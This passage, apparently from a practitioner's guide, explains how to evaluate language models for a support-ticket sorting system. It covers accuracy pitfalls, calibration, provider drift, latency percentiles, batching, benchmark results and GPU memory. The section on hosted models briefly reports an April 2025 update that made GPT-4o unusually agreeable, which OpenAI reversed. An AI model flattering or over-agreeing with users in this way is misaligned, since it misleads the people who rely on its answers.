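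Missing answers still affect the corrected scores. With the zero-shot prompt, Gemma-4-26B-A4B gave no readable answer to 67 of the 238 questions but got 147 of the other 171 right, or 86 percent. With few-shot examples, Gemma-4-E4B failed to give a readable answer to only 10 questions and got 75 percent of the rest right. The smaller model's higher TruthfulQA score therefore reflects its more readable answer format at least as much as its knowledge, although the questions the larger model left unanswered may have been harder.

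Faults elsewhere in a test can look like model errors too. Grynets and colleagues found that 109 failed translations of database code in their results came from a single network outage. The language model they used as a judge also changed its verdict on 16.2 percent of items when given them a second time. A practitioner can catch many such faults by reading a few dozen of the responses marked wrong and by scoring a program that always gives the same answer.

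### Inputs unlike the test set

The margin of error covers only new items of the same kind as the test items. If the support company tests its models on last year's messages and then launches a new product, customers will write about things that aren't in the test set. Messages may also contain more spelling mistakes because people type them on phones, or start coming from another country. The simplest measure of robustness to such changes is the drop in accuracy from the ordinary test set to one made of unfamiliar items.

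In Manik and Wang's results, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B both answered 79.0 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly with the zero-shot prompt. On the harder MATH questions, with the same prompt and answer format, Gemma-4-E4B scored 63.0 percent and Qwen3-8B scored 21.8 percent, a difference that the GSM8K scores alone would not reveal. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 63.9 percent, so it could solve many of these problems but failed to do so under the prompt that had worked on GSM8K.

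How much a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs matters depends on how common those inputs are. Suppose model A is 94 percent accurate on familiar messages and 80 percent on unfamiliar ones, while model B is 92 and 88 percent accurate. If a share s of all messages is unfamiliar, their overall accuracies are 94 − 14s and 92 − 4s percent. A scores higher on an ordinary test set of familiar messages, but B is the better choice once more than a fifth of messages are unfamiliar.

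### Unequal error rates between groups

Overall accuracy is an average over everybody who uses a system, so good results for a large group can hide poor results for a small one. Suppose one message in ten is in Polish and the rest are in English. A model with 95 percent accuracy in English and 75 percent in Polish has an overall accuracy of 93 percent. It ranks above a model with 92 percent accuracy in both languages, but it sends a quarter of the Polish messages to the wrong team. Macro F1 doesn't solve this, because it gives equal weight to each category of message, not to each group of customers.

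A model's accuracy can differ greatly between languages. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) translated a set of difficult exam questions to test models on the same questions in each language. In its first results, published in March 2025, the best models answered over 70 percent correctly in English but only around 40 percent in Swahili. Those models are old by now, and exam questions are harder than sorting messages, so the gap may be a different size for the support company. Still, the results show that a model's English score can be a poor predictor of its accuracy for users who write in another language.

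To find such gaps, a practitioner has to report accuracy for each group, and small groups need extra test items. If only 50 of 500 test messages are in Polish, an accuracy of 75 percent on them has a margin of plus or minus 12 points. The company would need about 500 Polish messages to bring that below 4 points. It should also check which errors the model makes in each group. Two groups can have the same accuracy even if the model misses most reports of stolen accounts in one and only confuses billing with delivery in the other.

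### Calibration and doubtful cases

Many models can give a confidence with each answer, expressed as a probability of being right. A model is well calibrated if these probabilities match its record, so that it is right on about 80 percent of the answers to which it assigns 80 percent confidence. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

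ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 support messages with these results:

| Average confidence | Messages | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of messages × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 582 | 97% | 1 point | 0.60 |
| 85% | 250 | 200 | 80% | 5 points | 1.25 |
| 60% | 150 | 75 | 50% | 10 points | 1.50 |

The ECE is 3.35 points, and the model is somewhat overconfident in every bin. Its overall accuracy is 85.7 percent.

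The company can use these confidences to decide which messages a person should sort. A mistake costs it 50 cents, as before. If a member of staff takes 20 seconds to sort a message correctly, that costs about 17 cents. Passing a message to a person saves money when

(1 − probability that the model is right) × cost of a mistake > cost of the person's time

With these costs, the company should pass messages to staff when the model has less than about a 67 percent chance of being right, which means the 150 in the bottom row. The software then handles the other 850 with 92 percent accuracy, and the total cost of mistakes and staff time falls from $71.50 to $59. If the company also passed the 250 messages in the middle row to staff, accuracy on the rest would rise to 97 percent, but the total cost would rise to about $76.

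Confidences help in choosing which messages to pass on only if they tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A model with 85.7 percent accuracy that gave every message a confidence of 85.7 percent would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidences would be no help in making that choice. The ECE also changes with the number and width of the bins used to calculate it, so two published figures may not be comparable.

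Accuracy alone gives a model no credit for recognising doubtful cases. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly, got 75 percent wrong and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly, got 26 percent wrong and declined 52 percent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on over half the questions it answered. These figures measure how often a model declines, not its calibration error.

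Confidence scores are easier to get from some models than from others. An encoder fine-tuned for classification outputs a probability for every category. Hosted models compute probabilities for each token they write, but many providers don't pass them on. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a request to every model on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) that replied, 164 returned the probabilities. With the others, a user has to ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

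### Hosted models that change

The provider of a hosted model can change its weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or software without changing its name, whereas a company that runs its own copy of a model can keep that copy unchanged. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model kept the same general name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

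To find out how often such changes happen, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for over four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary a little even without such changes, because a server processes each request together with others, so they counted only large and lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers didn't measure whether accuracy changed, and some of the shifts may have come from harmless changes to software or hardware.

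One study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the system identifier that OpenAI attaches to its responses and found between 37 and 223 different identifiers for each of six model names in two months of 2026. Even a dated version of GPT-4o, which should stay fixed, had 129. The studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that a provider can change its systems constantly without much effect on the answers. A new identifier is a reason to test the model again, but it doesn't prove that the model has become worse.

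Providers that host the same open weights can also deliver different results. *Forty Questions* (2026) examined 104 endpoints for 14 open models and found that prices for one model differed by a factor of up to thirty. Some providers store the weights with fewer bits, which can alter answers, and some don't disclose whether they do. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that speed, maximum text length and error handling also vary between providers, but did not compare answer quality.

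*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the developers of the Kimi models, reports widespread differences in quality between their own service and other companies' versions of the models. It traces many users' complaints to wrong settings for how the model picks its words. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), evaluators noticed from the short responses that gpt-oss-120b, reached through OpenRouter, was using less reasoning than advertised, so they switched to another provider for their test.

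Small samples can exaggerate differences between providers of the same model. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, one provider's version of gpt-oss-20b scored 23 points below the model's average on matching problem types, but the comparison covered only nine types. A comparison across 141 types found no difference between one provider's version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and that model's average.

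A practitioner can guard against these changes by recording the provider, the exact model name and the date of each test, as *AcuityBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, does. The support company can also rerun its 500 labelled messages every month. By comparing the old and new answers to each message, it can detect a smaller decline than it could with a fresh sample. Between these tests, it could use the method of Chauvin and colleagues to check cheaply for changes, since hourly checks of one endpoint cost about 14 cents a year at the prices they used.

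## Response time and throughput

When a customer types a message into the support company's chat window, the wait before the software sends it to a team has up to four parts:

1. The message travels over the network to the machine that runs the model, and the answer travels back.
2. The message queues until the machine has room for it.
3. The model reads the instructions and the message, a stage that engineers call prefill. A text-writing model also fills its key-value cache here, a store of intermediate results that it reuses for every later token.
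4. The model writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding.

Decoding, in which a model writes its output, is often the slowest stage of running a text-generating model. A GPU can process many input tokens in parallel, but each output token depends on the ones before it, so the model normally has to run through all its layers for every token it writes. An encoder skips decoding because it outputs a label as soon as it has read the text.

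### A formula for latency

A common approximation for text-writing models is

latency ≈ TTFT + (n − 1) × TPOT

TTFT is the time to first token. Laurent (2026), in *Measuring AI Serving Performance*, quotes a definition of it as the time from sending the request to receiving the first piece of output, which includes network delay, queueing and processing the prompt. TPOT is the average time per output token after the first, and n is the number of output tokens.

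MLPerf Inference, a benchmark that hardware makers use to compare the speed of their systems, provides realistic latency limits. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium that runs the benchmark, sets them for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the interactive scenario, the first token must arrive within 2 seconds and later tokens must take at most 15 milliseconds each. The more relaxed server scenario allows 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds. The table applies these limits to a model that answers with a one-token label and to one that first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

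| Limits | Label only | 2,000 tokens of reasoning, then the label |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | 2 s | 2 + 2,000 × 0.015 = 32 s |
| Server | 3 s | 3 + 2,000 × 0.080 = 163 s |

A one-word label may take two or three tokens, which adds less than a fifth of a second, while the reasoning adds half a minute or more. Reasoning also makes time to first token misleading, because the first token begins the reasoning and the company can't route the message until the label arrives at the end.

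The formula fits Manik and Wang's timings of Phi-4-Reasoning, which come to about 19 milliseconds per token at all three length limits. At that speed, 2,000 tokens would take 38 seconds.

The share of response time spent reading the prompt, rather than writing the answer, depends on the machine. Tu, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Latency Prediction for Fast LLM Screening on Heterogeneous Edge Devices*, timed SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on two computers. On a desktop graphics card of the RTX 3090 class, reading took 34 milliseconds of about one second, or 3 percent. On an Orange Pi 5 Pro, a cheap single-board computer, it took 4.5 of 10.3 seconds, or 44 percent. The prompts differed and the Orange Pi ran a compressed version of the model, so this isn't a clean comparison of the devices, but a page of instructions adds much more delay on the Orange Pi.

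Serving software, the program that passes requests to a model, can avoid some of this work. If every message comes with the same page of instructions, the software can save and reuse the intermediate results for that page. NVIDIA (2026) lists this technique, prefix caching, among those that contributed to its latest benchmark results.

Time per token also varies. It tends to rise as the text gets longer and the server gets busier. It falls with speculative decoding, in which a small add-on guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Predictable text is therefore generated faster than surprising text. MLCommons allows speculative decoding in its interactive test of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, but forbids submitters from manipulating how many guesses the model accepts.

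### Why the slowest requests matter

Suppose 98 percent of the support company's messages take 0.3 seconds and 2 percent take 15. The mean is about 0.6 seconds, which matches neither group. The p50 and p95 are both 0.3 seconds, while the p99 is 15. If the company handles a million messages a month, 20,000 of them take 15 seconds. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, likewise argues that p95 and p99 matter more than the average for interactive systems.

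Slow requests affect even more people when one task needs several requests. If each request has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the p99, the chance that at least one of k requests does so is 1 − 0.99^k. That is about 10 percent for 10 requests and 63 percent for the 100 requests an AI agent might make during a long task. (The calculation assumes that slow requests occur independently. In practice they cluster at busy times.)

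Estimating a high percentile reliably takes many measurements. In a test of 100 requests, the p99 depends on the slowest one or two, so a single network fault can change it greatly. Percentiles of separate stages also don't add up to the percentile of the total, because the requests with a slow first token may not be the ones that generate the remaining tokens slowly. MLPerf's limits apply at the 99th percentile, so at most 1 percent of requests can exceed each limit. A system that just meets both interactive limits would finish at least 98 percent of the 2,001-token answers within 32 seconds.

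Queues cause many of the slowest responses. For a machine that handles one request at a time, a standard result from queueing theory is

mean latency = S / (1 − u)

where S is the average processing time and u is the share of time the machine is busy. The result assumes that requests arrive at random and that processing times vary widely, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Under the same assumptions, the p99 is about 4.6 times the mean.

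Suppose the company runs a model that needs half a second per message. During working hours, 1.6 messages arrive per second, so the machine is busy 80 percent of the time. Mean latency is 2.5 seconds and p99 latency is 11.5 seconds. If traffic rises to 1.9 messages per second, an increase of less than a fifth, the mean rises to 10 seconds and the p99 to 46. A test that sends one message at a time, as Manik and Wang's did, would measure half a second in both cases. MLPerf's server and interactive tests of DeepSeek-R1 avoid this problem by sending requests at random intervals.

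If nobody is waiting for the answers, p99 hardly matters, and the mean processing time is enough to estimate the machine time for a month of messages.

### What batching gains and costs

Serving software can raise throughput by processing several requests together. A GPU has to fetch the model's weights from its memory to generate a token, but it can then use them for many requests in little extra time. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A system that processes a batch of 100 examples in one second has a throughput of 100 examples per second, but its latency is one second, not a hundredth of a second.

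Filling a batch also takes time. At 1.6 messages a second, the first message in a batch of 16 would wait about 9 seconds for the other 15. Current serving programs avoid most of that wait by adding new requests to a batch that is already running. Even with these programs, each step takes longer once the batch is large enough to keep the GPU fully occupied, so every user's answer appears more slowly.

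The MLPerf results published in April 2026 show how much latency limits can reduce throughput. NVIDIA ran DeepSeek-R1 on 288 GPUs, and StorageReview reports a throughput of 2.49 million tokens per second in the offline scenario, which has no latency limit. In the server scenario, where the first token had to arrive within 2 seconds and each later one within 80 milliseconds, throughput was 1.56 million tokens per second, 38 percent lower.

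Under heavy load, a system can have high total throughput and still keep each user waiting a long time. The cloud company CoreWeave published a July 2026 result for DeepSeek-R1 with 16,384 concurrent requests. The system generated 441,740 tokens per second in total, or about 27 per second for each request. For one request in twenty, the first token took more than 5.77 seconds to arrive. At the average rate, a 2,000-token answer would take over a minute.

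Both results describe one level of load. In *MLPerf Endpoints*, a newer benchmark, submitters test a system at several levels and plot total throughput against the speed each user gets. MLCommons (2026) shows the results as steps between measured points instead of a smooth curve, because a curve can suggest performance the system never reached and hide sudden jumps in p99 latency.

Even so, a seller can choose which point to advertise. NVIDIA compared two of its systems running Kimi K3, a large open model, at points where each user got at least 50 tokens per second. The newer system, Vera Rubin, delivered about 11 times as many tokens per second per kilowatt. But a tenth of its requests waited more than 4.7 seconds for the first token, compared with 2.3 seconds on the older system, because it was handling 1,024 requests at once instead of 48. A chat service that needs 90 percent of its answers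 to begin within 3 seconds couldn't run Vera Rubin at that load. The Vera Rubin figures were still provisional when NVIDIA published them.

MLPerf also tests the speed and accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on different tasks and at different settings. Submitters measure speed on summaries of medical articles, at low reasoning effort, with an average output of 1,250 tokens. They measure accuracy on hard mathematics, science and programming problems, at high effort, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. At 15 milliseconds per token, an answer of the maximum length would take about eight minutes. MLCommons checks that systems remain accurate in their speed-test configuration, so submitters can't gain speed by damaging the model. Still, a practitioner shouldn't expect the accuracy of the high-effort test at the speed of the low-effort one.

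### Why size and operation counts are poor substitutes

Measuring latency takes work, and the result applies only to the set-up tested. So researchers have often reported figures that don't depend on the machine, such as the number of parameters or the number of arithmetic operations per input. Dehghani and colleagues found in 2021 that these figures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Whether a language model looks efficient can depend on which measure researchers use. A standard Transformer has separate weights for each layer. A Universal Transformer reuses one set of weights for all its layers, so it has few parameters and looks efficient when researchers plot quality against parameters, but it does as much arithmetic as a standard model of the same depth. A Switch Transformer has a huge number of parameters, divided into many groups, and uses only a few groups for each token.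 It therefore does little arithmetic and looks efficient when researchers plot quality against operations or speed.

Many current models, like the Switch Transformer, use only some of their parameters for each token. For instance, gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token. Its total size is therefore a good guide to how much memory it needs but a poor one to its speed.

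Dehghani and colleagues also timed versions of an image model that cut a picture into patches of different sizes. The version with the largest patches had 10 percent more parameters than the one with the smallest, yet it took 0.11 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.17, because it had far fewer patches to process. Similarly, a language model needs more computation for a long message than for a short one, although its size stays the same.

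Operation counts are a better guide to speed than parameter counts, but they leave out the time spent moving data and the order in which operations must happen. A GPU can do a thousand multiplications at once if they are independent, but not if each depends on the previous result. A deep model can therefore be slower than a wide, shallow one that does the same amount of arithmetic. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting all available indicators and limiting any claim about efficiency to the set-up in which it was tested. They add that the indicators mostly agree within a single family of models.

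*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) identified another cause. A model's layers run on the GPU, but a program on the computer's main processor has to launch each operation. If an operation finishes before the program can launch the next, the GPU sits idle, and the total time depends on the number of launches instead of the amount of arithmetic. Fernandez and colleagues call this overhead the framework tax, after software frameworks such as PyTorch, which researchers use to build models.

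They timed BERT-Base, a standard encoder, on an RTX-8000 workstation GPU, averaging 100 runs after 10 warm-up runs. With PyTorch, making the job bigger had no effect on latency:

| Model | Batch size | Tokens per text | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1 | 128 | 13.6 ms |
| BERT-Base | 4 | 128 | 13.4 ms |
| BERT-Base | 1 | 512 | 13.4 ms |
| BERT with layers twice as wide | 1 | 128 | 13.4 ms |

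At these speeds, the support company could sort a million messages in 3.8 hours one at a time, or in under an hour in batches of four. Batching adds no latency here, apart from any wait to fill the batch. Once batches are large enough that the GPU's computation takes as long as launching its kernels, latency rises with batch size.

TorchScript and ONNX Runtime reduced the overhead by analysing a model in advance and merging some of its operations, so there were fewer to launch. At batch size 1 and half precision (16 bits per number), TorchScript gave an average speed-up of 34 percent over ordinary PyTorch, and ONNX Runtime gave 71 percent. Above a batch size of 16, the choice of software made little difference.

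Some models designed for efficiency were slower in use. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers and needs 42 percent fewer operations than BERT for similar accuracy. It trained faster than BERT, but its inference was slower at small batch sizes because the shortening steps added kernel launches, and it was still slower at larger ones. SqueezeBERT and MobileBERT, built for phones, were also slower than BERT at small batch sizes, though faster at large ones. Faster hardware didn't always help either. BERT took longer to process a single text on an A100 GPU than on the older V100, although the A100 can do 2.75 times as much arithmetic per second.

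### How much current software has changed the picture

Fernandez and colleagues tested software from 2022. One of the remedies they examined, CUDA Graphs, records all of a model's GPU operations once and replays them with a single launch. Widely used serving programs such as vLLM now do this by default. Software for large models has also improved in other ways. NVIDIA's latest submissions merge more operations and generate several tokens per step. According to a summary on daily.dev, software improvements made one NVIDIA system 2.77 times faster on DeepSeek-R1 within six months.

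The gains continued in MLPerf Inference v6.1, published in September 2026. Rißka's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that one unchanged Intel set-up was up to 36 percent faster than in the previous round, and that results overall were about 5.7 times higher than a year earlier, partly because of new hardware. A latency measured in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the same model today. Companies are also difficult to compare within a round. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel submitted different configurations, models and scenarios for the April results, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

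MLPerf submissions come from specialists who tune large systems for weeks, but launch overhead still seems to matter for small models on ordinary set-ups. On an RTX 3090-class GPU, Tu and colleagues found that SmolLM2-1.7B generated 64 tokens per second and SmolLM2-135M only 54, although the larger model has over twelve times as many parameters. The 360-million-parameter model was the slowest, at 46. Tu and colleagues list launch overhead among the possible causes.

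The number of layers supports that explanation. According to their published configurations, the three models have 30, 24 and 32 layers respectively. The time per token divided by the number of layers is nearly constant, at 0.62, 0.65 and 0.68 milliseconds, although the layers differ greatly in size. Fernandez and colleagues had observed the same relationship and concluded that depth predicts latency reasonably well when launches are the bottleneck. However, each speed in this test is an average over only nine requests.

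Cersosimo's timings follow a similar pattern. Cersosimo gave small models 1,085 multiple-choice questions, and the models below answered in about two tokens, much like a model sorting support messages. The layer counts again come from the models' published configurations.

| Model | Layers | Average latency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 16 | 53 ms | 34.2% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 24 | 58 ms | 42.8% |
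| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 72 ms | 67.1% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 30 | 79 ms | 30.1% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 32 | 74 ms | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 36 | 93 ms | 75.7% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 40 | 99 ms | 64.6% |

Latency almost always rises with the number of layers, but a model with more parameters can still be faster. On this set-up, SmolLM2 1.7B is both faster and more accurate than SmolLM2 135M, the smallest model, so choosing the 135M model for its speed would be a mistake.

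Depth doesn't reliably predict response time for every design. Another model, Qwen3.5 2B, took 267 milliseconds, nearly three times as long as the larger Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. Cersosimo doesn't explain the delay. Fernandez and colleagues found that unusual types of layer often run slowly because software developers have not yet optimised them, which may be the cause here. Qwen3.5 2B also took almost four times as long as Qwen2.5 1.5B in this set-up, though their scores of 65.0 and 67.1 percent were not significantly different.

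The framework tax is thus mainly a problem for small models answering a few requests at a time. On a busy server with a large model, the GPU has enough work to stay busy during the launches, so they add little delay. The tax does affect the support company's encoder, but even 13 milliseconds of mostly wasted time is too short for a customer to notice.

### Predicting latency on an untested device

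A company that wants its model to run on customers' phones can't easily time every model on every phone. Tu and colleagues tried to predict these times instead by training a neural network on descriptions of the device, model, software and prompt, together with measurements such as temperature and processor frequency taken while the models ran. The network predicted how long a model would take to read the prompt, how long it would take to write the response, and the total time.

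When the training data included the phone being tested, the predicted total was off by an average of 12 percent for a Google Pixel 8 and 6 percent for a Pixel 8 Pro. A simpler version without the readings did about as well. Training on one phone and predicting for the other was a harder test, even though the two phones came out together and have the same processor chip.

| Trained on | Predicting for | Test runs on the new phone | Average error |
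|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8 Pro | Pixel 8 | 0 | 73% |
| Pixel 8 Pro | Pixel 8 | 6 | 18% |
| Pixel 8 | Pixel 8 Pro | 0 | 391% |
| Pixel 8 | Pixel 8 Pro | 20 | 32% |

Without any runs from the new phone, Tu and colleagues' predictions were worse than guessing the average latency every time. They measure this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. When they trained on 204 examples from the Pixel 8 Pro and predicted latency on the Pixel 8, adding six Pixel 8 runs raised R² from −0.97 to 0.94. When they trained on 56 examples from the Pixel 8 and predicted latency on the Pixel 8 Pro, adding 20 Pixel 8 Pro runs raised it from −28 to only 0.41, probably because they had fewer training examples.

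With an average error of 18 percent, the method can identify models that are several times too slow, but not the faster of two models with similar speeds. Its practical value is also uncertain, because Tu and colleagues tested it only on choices among two or three models, and timing that few directly is simpler.

### What a latency figure must come with

A latency figure is of use to another practitioner only if it comes with these conditions:

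- The hardware, including the number of GPUs and, for small models, the main processor that launches the operations.
- The serving software and its version, the precision of the weights, and the date of the test.
- The batch size, or the number of requests in progress at once.
- The length of the input and output in tokens, including any hidden reasoning, and whether the software reused earlier work on the same instructions.
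- The load, meaning how many requests arrived per second and whether they came at random or one after another.
- The percentile, and the number of requests behind it.
- The start and end of the measurement. A time taken on the server leaves out the network, and a time to first token leaves out most of the writing.

NVIDIA's comparison of its two systems meets most of these conditions. A footnote gives the number of GPUs, the number of simultaneous requests, the p90 time to first token, the throughput and the power, and the input lengths appear elsewhere in the post. The test consists of long sessions with AI agents, where the median input grows from about 30,000 tokens to about 200,000 by the 300th response. A company that sorts hundred-word messages would therefore have to run its own test.

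## Memory

A server can raise its throughput by processing many requests together, but only if its GPU has enough memory for them all. While a text-writing model runs, its weights take up a fixed amount of memory, and its key-value cache grows with every token it reads or writes. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for a model with 13 billion parameters on a 40-gigabyte GPU, the weights took about 65 percent of the memory and the cache close to 30 percent. The small remainder was working space for the calculation in progress and for the software itself.

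### How much a model needs

The weights are easy to estimate:

weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

The cache holds two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, for each token in each layer. To write a new token, the model compares it with the stored keys and combines the stored values. Each layer makes several such comparisons in parallel, and engineers call each one a head. The size of the cache is

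cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters. Each takes 2 bytes in 16-bit form, so the weights need about 16 GB. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and 8 key-value heads for the model, and its other dimensions imply a head size of 128. The cache therefore needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. For a user with 8,192 tokens of text, that is about 1.07 GB. Sixteen such users need about 17.2 GB of cache, slightly more than the weights.

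The support company's requests are much shorter, at 1,100 tokens each, so 16 of them need about 2.1 GiB of cache, or less if the software keeps a single copy of the instructions they share. A fine-tuned encoder generates no text, so it needs no key-value cache. BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters, so its weights take 0.22 GB.

The formulas match memory figures from a real server. *Max_model_len vs GPU memory Usage*, a 2026 thread on the forum of the serving program vLLM, includes the log of a server running Llama 3.2 3B on a T4, an older 16-gigabyte GPU. In that log, the weights took 6.02 GiB and the working space 1.22 GiB, which left 5.83 GiB for the cache. That was enough for 6.66 requests of 8,192 tokens each, which works out to 112 KiB per token. The formula gives the same figure for this model's 28 layers.

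A model's size is a poor guide to its cache:

| Model | Parameters | Cache per token, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 512 KiB |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 56 KiB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 128 KiB |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 800 KiB |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 320 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion | 69 KiB |

The figures for the two 7B models come from *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026), and those for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B come from *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Tejinder Singh, 2026). The original LLaMA stores separate keys and values for each of its 32 heads, while Qwen2.5-7B shares 4 sets among 28 heads. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of the keys and values (*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025).

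Shrinking a model's cache to save memory can weaken the model in ways that a test with short questions won't reveal. The first version of Mistral 7B keeps only the last 4,096 tokens in its cache, so the cache never exceeds 512 MiB. Kannekanti and colleagues hid a five-digit number in long filler text and asked the model for it at the end. Mistral found the number in all 72 trials where it lay within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it lay 4,098 or more tokens away.

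The language of a text also affects how much memory a model needs to process it. With Qwen2.5's vocabulary, sentences from a set of news articles averaged 27 tokens in English and 121 in Hindi translation, so the Hindi version fills about four and a half times as much cache.

### A model that does not fit

Memory acts as a threshold, whereas latency usually worsens gradually. If a model doesn't fit on a user's hardware, it can't run, so its accuracy is irrelevant to that user. Once it fits, saving more memory helps only if it makes room for more requests or allows a cheaper machine.

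Llama 3.1 8B does not quite fit on a T4, because the weights alone take about 15 GiB and the card has 14.56 GiB of usable memory. A 24 GB card can run the model, but if the software may use 90 percent of the card's memory and needs 1.5 GiB of working space, about 5 GiB remains for the cache. That is enough for five users with 8,192 tokens each. Serving all 16 users requires a card with 40 or 48 GB.

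A practitioner can get past the threshold by giving up something else. vLLM's *Conserving Memory* suggests splitting a model across several GPUs, storing its weights with fewer bits, shortening the maximum text length, or limiting the number of simultaneous requests. Splitting isn't always enough. Llama 3 70B's weights take up 140 GB in 16-bit form, so the model needs at least two 80 GB GPUs. Two GPUs leave less than 20 GB for the cache, but Singh calculates that a single request of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB.

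Memory can also run out while a server is handling requests. When the cache is full, vLLM removes some requests from it and recomputes their entries later, which makes those requests slower. A memory shortage may therefore first appear as higher p99 latency.

Memory use also depends on how the serving software allocates the cache. Earlier programs reserved enough space for each request to reach its maximum length, and Kwon and colleagues found that only 20 to 38 percent of the cache memory held actual tokens. Their program, vLLM, allocates the cache in small blocks as a text grows. It achieved two to four times the throughput of earlier programs at the same latency, with the same models on the same GPUs.

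### Mixture-of-experts models

Models such as gpt-oss-120b have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Some layers contain many separate blocks called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token.

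A mixture-of-experts model's memory needs depend on its total number of parameters. The software must keep all the experts available because the next token may need different ones, as *MoE-CORE* (2026) explains. The number of active parameters mainly affects the amount of arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, V4-Flash's weights take 284 GB. A conventional 13-billion-parameter model does roughly as much arithmetic per token, but its weights take only 13 GB.

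Most companies cannot run the largest open models because they need too much memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, and NVIDIA describes the hardware it needs as data-centre scale. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill thirty 80-gigabyte GPUs. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the top model in Manik and Wang's comparison, uses about 4 billion of its roughly 26 billion parameters per token, yet it took up 48.1 GB of GPU memory.

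Software can keep some experts in the computer's ordinary memory and copy them to the GPU when the router picks them. But the router's choices vary from token to token and layer to layer, so the copying can slow the model down.

### Memory for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes far more memory than running the model. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of every parameter, and the common Adam method also keeps two running averages per parameter to set the size of each adjustment. According to *OOM* (2026), these three numbers take 12 bytes per parameter, in addition to the working weights and the gradients (the computed direction of adjustment for each parameter). If the working weights and gradients take 2 bytes each, the total is 16 bytes per parameter. Llama 3.1 8B would then need 128 GB, eight times what its weights take when the model runs.

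Training also requires storing intermediate results, which can take more memory than everything else combined. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) calculates that one set-up for training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs needs 199.5 GB per GPU before any memory-saving techniques are applied, of which intermediate results take 131 GB.

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, reduced the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, so that it fits on a single GPU. They built on an earlier method, LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

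output = X × W + s × X × L₁ × L₂

X is the input to a layer, W is its frozen weight matrix, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only L₁ and L₂, two thin matrices called adapters. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, L₁ and L₂ together contain about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many. The software needs to store Adam's averages only for the adapters.

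QLoRA also stores W in 4-bit form and converts it back to 16 bits for each calculation. When Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA this way, the frozen model took 5,048 MB and the adapters took 26 MB. Gradients for the layers' inputs took another 567 MB. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them could reduce this to 18 MB per text.

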